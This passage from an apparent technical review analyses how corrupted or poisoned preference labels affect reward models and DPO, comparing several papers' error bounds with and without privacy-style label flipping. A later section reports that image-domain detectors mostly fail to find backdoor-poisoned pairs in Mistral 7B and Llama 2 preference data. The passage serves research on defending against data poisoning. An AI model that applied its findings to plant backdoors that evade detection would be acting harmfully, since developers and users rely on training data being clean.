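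The trimming step does not require a separate reward model. If the policy and reward model share features and have matching parameter limits, substituting $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ gives every label the same probability under DPO as under the reward model, so trimmed likelihood would drop the same comparisons. Standard DPO lacks the second stage, which accounts for uncertainty about the reward.

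Zhou and colleagues analyse both routes together. Their attacker can inspect the data and set a share $\alpha$ of the labels. They also consider local privacy, in which each annotator's label is flipped at random with a known probability before anyone sees it, and they correct for these flips the same way rDPO does. Without privacy, their loss is the ordinary logistic loss, so the result describes the damage to DPO when its only defence is a limit on its parameters.

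For both routes, the bound on the error in the fitted weights includes a term of order $\sqrt\alpha/\gamma$ that more data cannot remove. The factor $1/\gamma$ grows exponentially with the largest reward gap the model can express. If that gap is 5, $1/\gamma$ is about 150, and 1% corruption adds 15 times an unspecified constant to the bound on the typical error in a reward gap. That error can never exceed 10, so the bound is useful only for small gaps or very little corruption. If the data cover every feature direction, $\alpha$ replaces $\sqrt\alpha$, but $1/\gamma$ remains. Zhou and colleagues argue that a proof error led Mandal and colleagues to omit this factor from their corresponding result. The July 2026 version of Mandal and colleagues' paper includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the feature vectors.

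The bound is worse when corruption comes after the privacy step. If that step flips 25% of the labels, an attacker who acts afterwards adds twice as much to the bound as one who acts before, because correcting for the flips also doubles the effect of the false labels. For random flips alone, the analysis also improves the guarantee for rDPO, whose error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, compared with $1/n^{1/4}$ in the general result of Chowdhury and colleagues.

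Neither paper proves that corrupted labels do more damage on one route than the other. Mandal and colleagues do not analyse DPO. Zhou and colleagues give upper bounds for both routes that differ mainly in the coverage they require, but a larger upper bound does not prove a larger loss. Zhou and colleagues also cite Song and colleagues for the claim that DPO actually needs broader coverage, but that result is about responses missing from the data, not false labels.

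### Looking for poisoned pairs

A developer could instead try to find and remove the false comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested several detection methods from image classification against their DPO backdoors, and most failed.

The spectral method relies on poisoned images standing out along the main direction of variation in a network's internal representations. On Mistral 7B, the poisoned pairs did not stand out along that direction in either of the last two layers, so removing the 10% of pairs furthest along it missed most of them. Another method groups examples by their last-layer gradients and discards small, isolated groups. On a Llama 2 model with 5% poison, the mostly poisoned groups held only one to five examples each, too few for their removal to matter.

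The high-loss filter failed on Mistral 7B, and DR-DPO and trimmed likelihood may fail too because they also discount comparisons that the model fits badly. Trimmed likelihood repeatedly chooses which comparisons to use during fitting, so it might catch some poisoned ones that a single filtering pass misses, but Mandal and colleagues did not test it against backdoors in language models.
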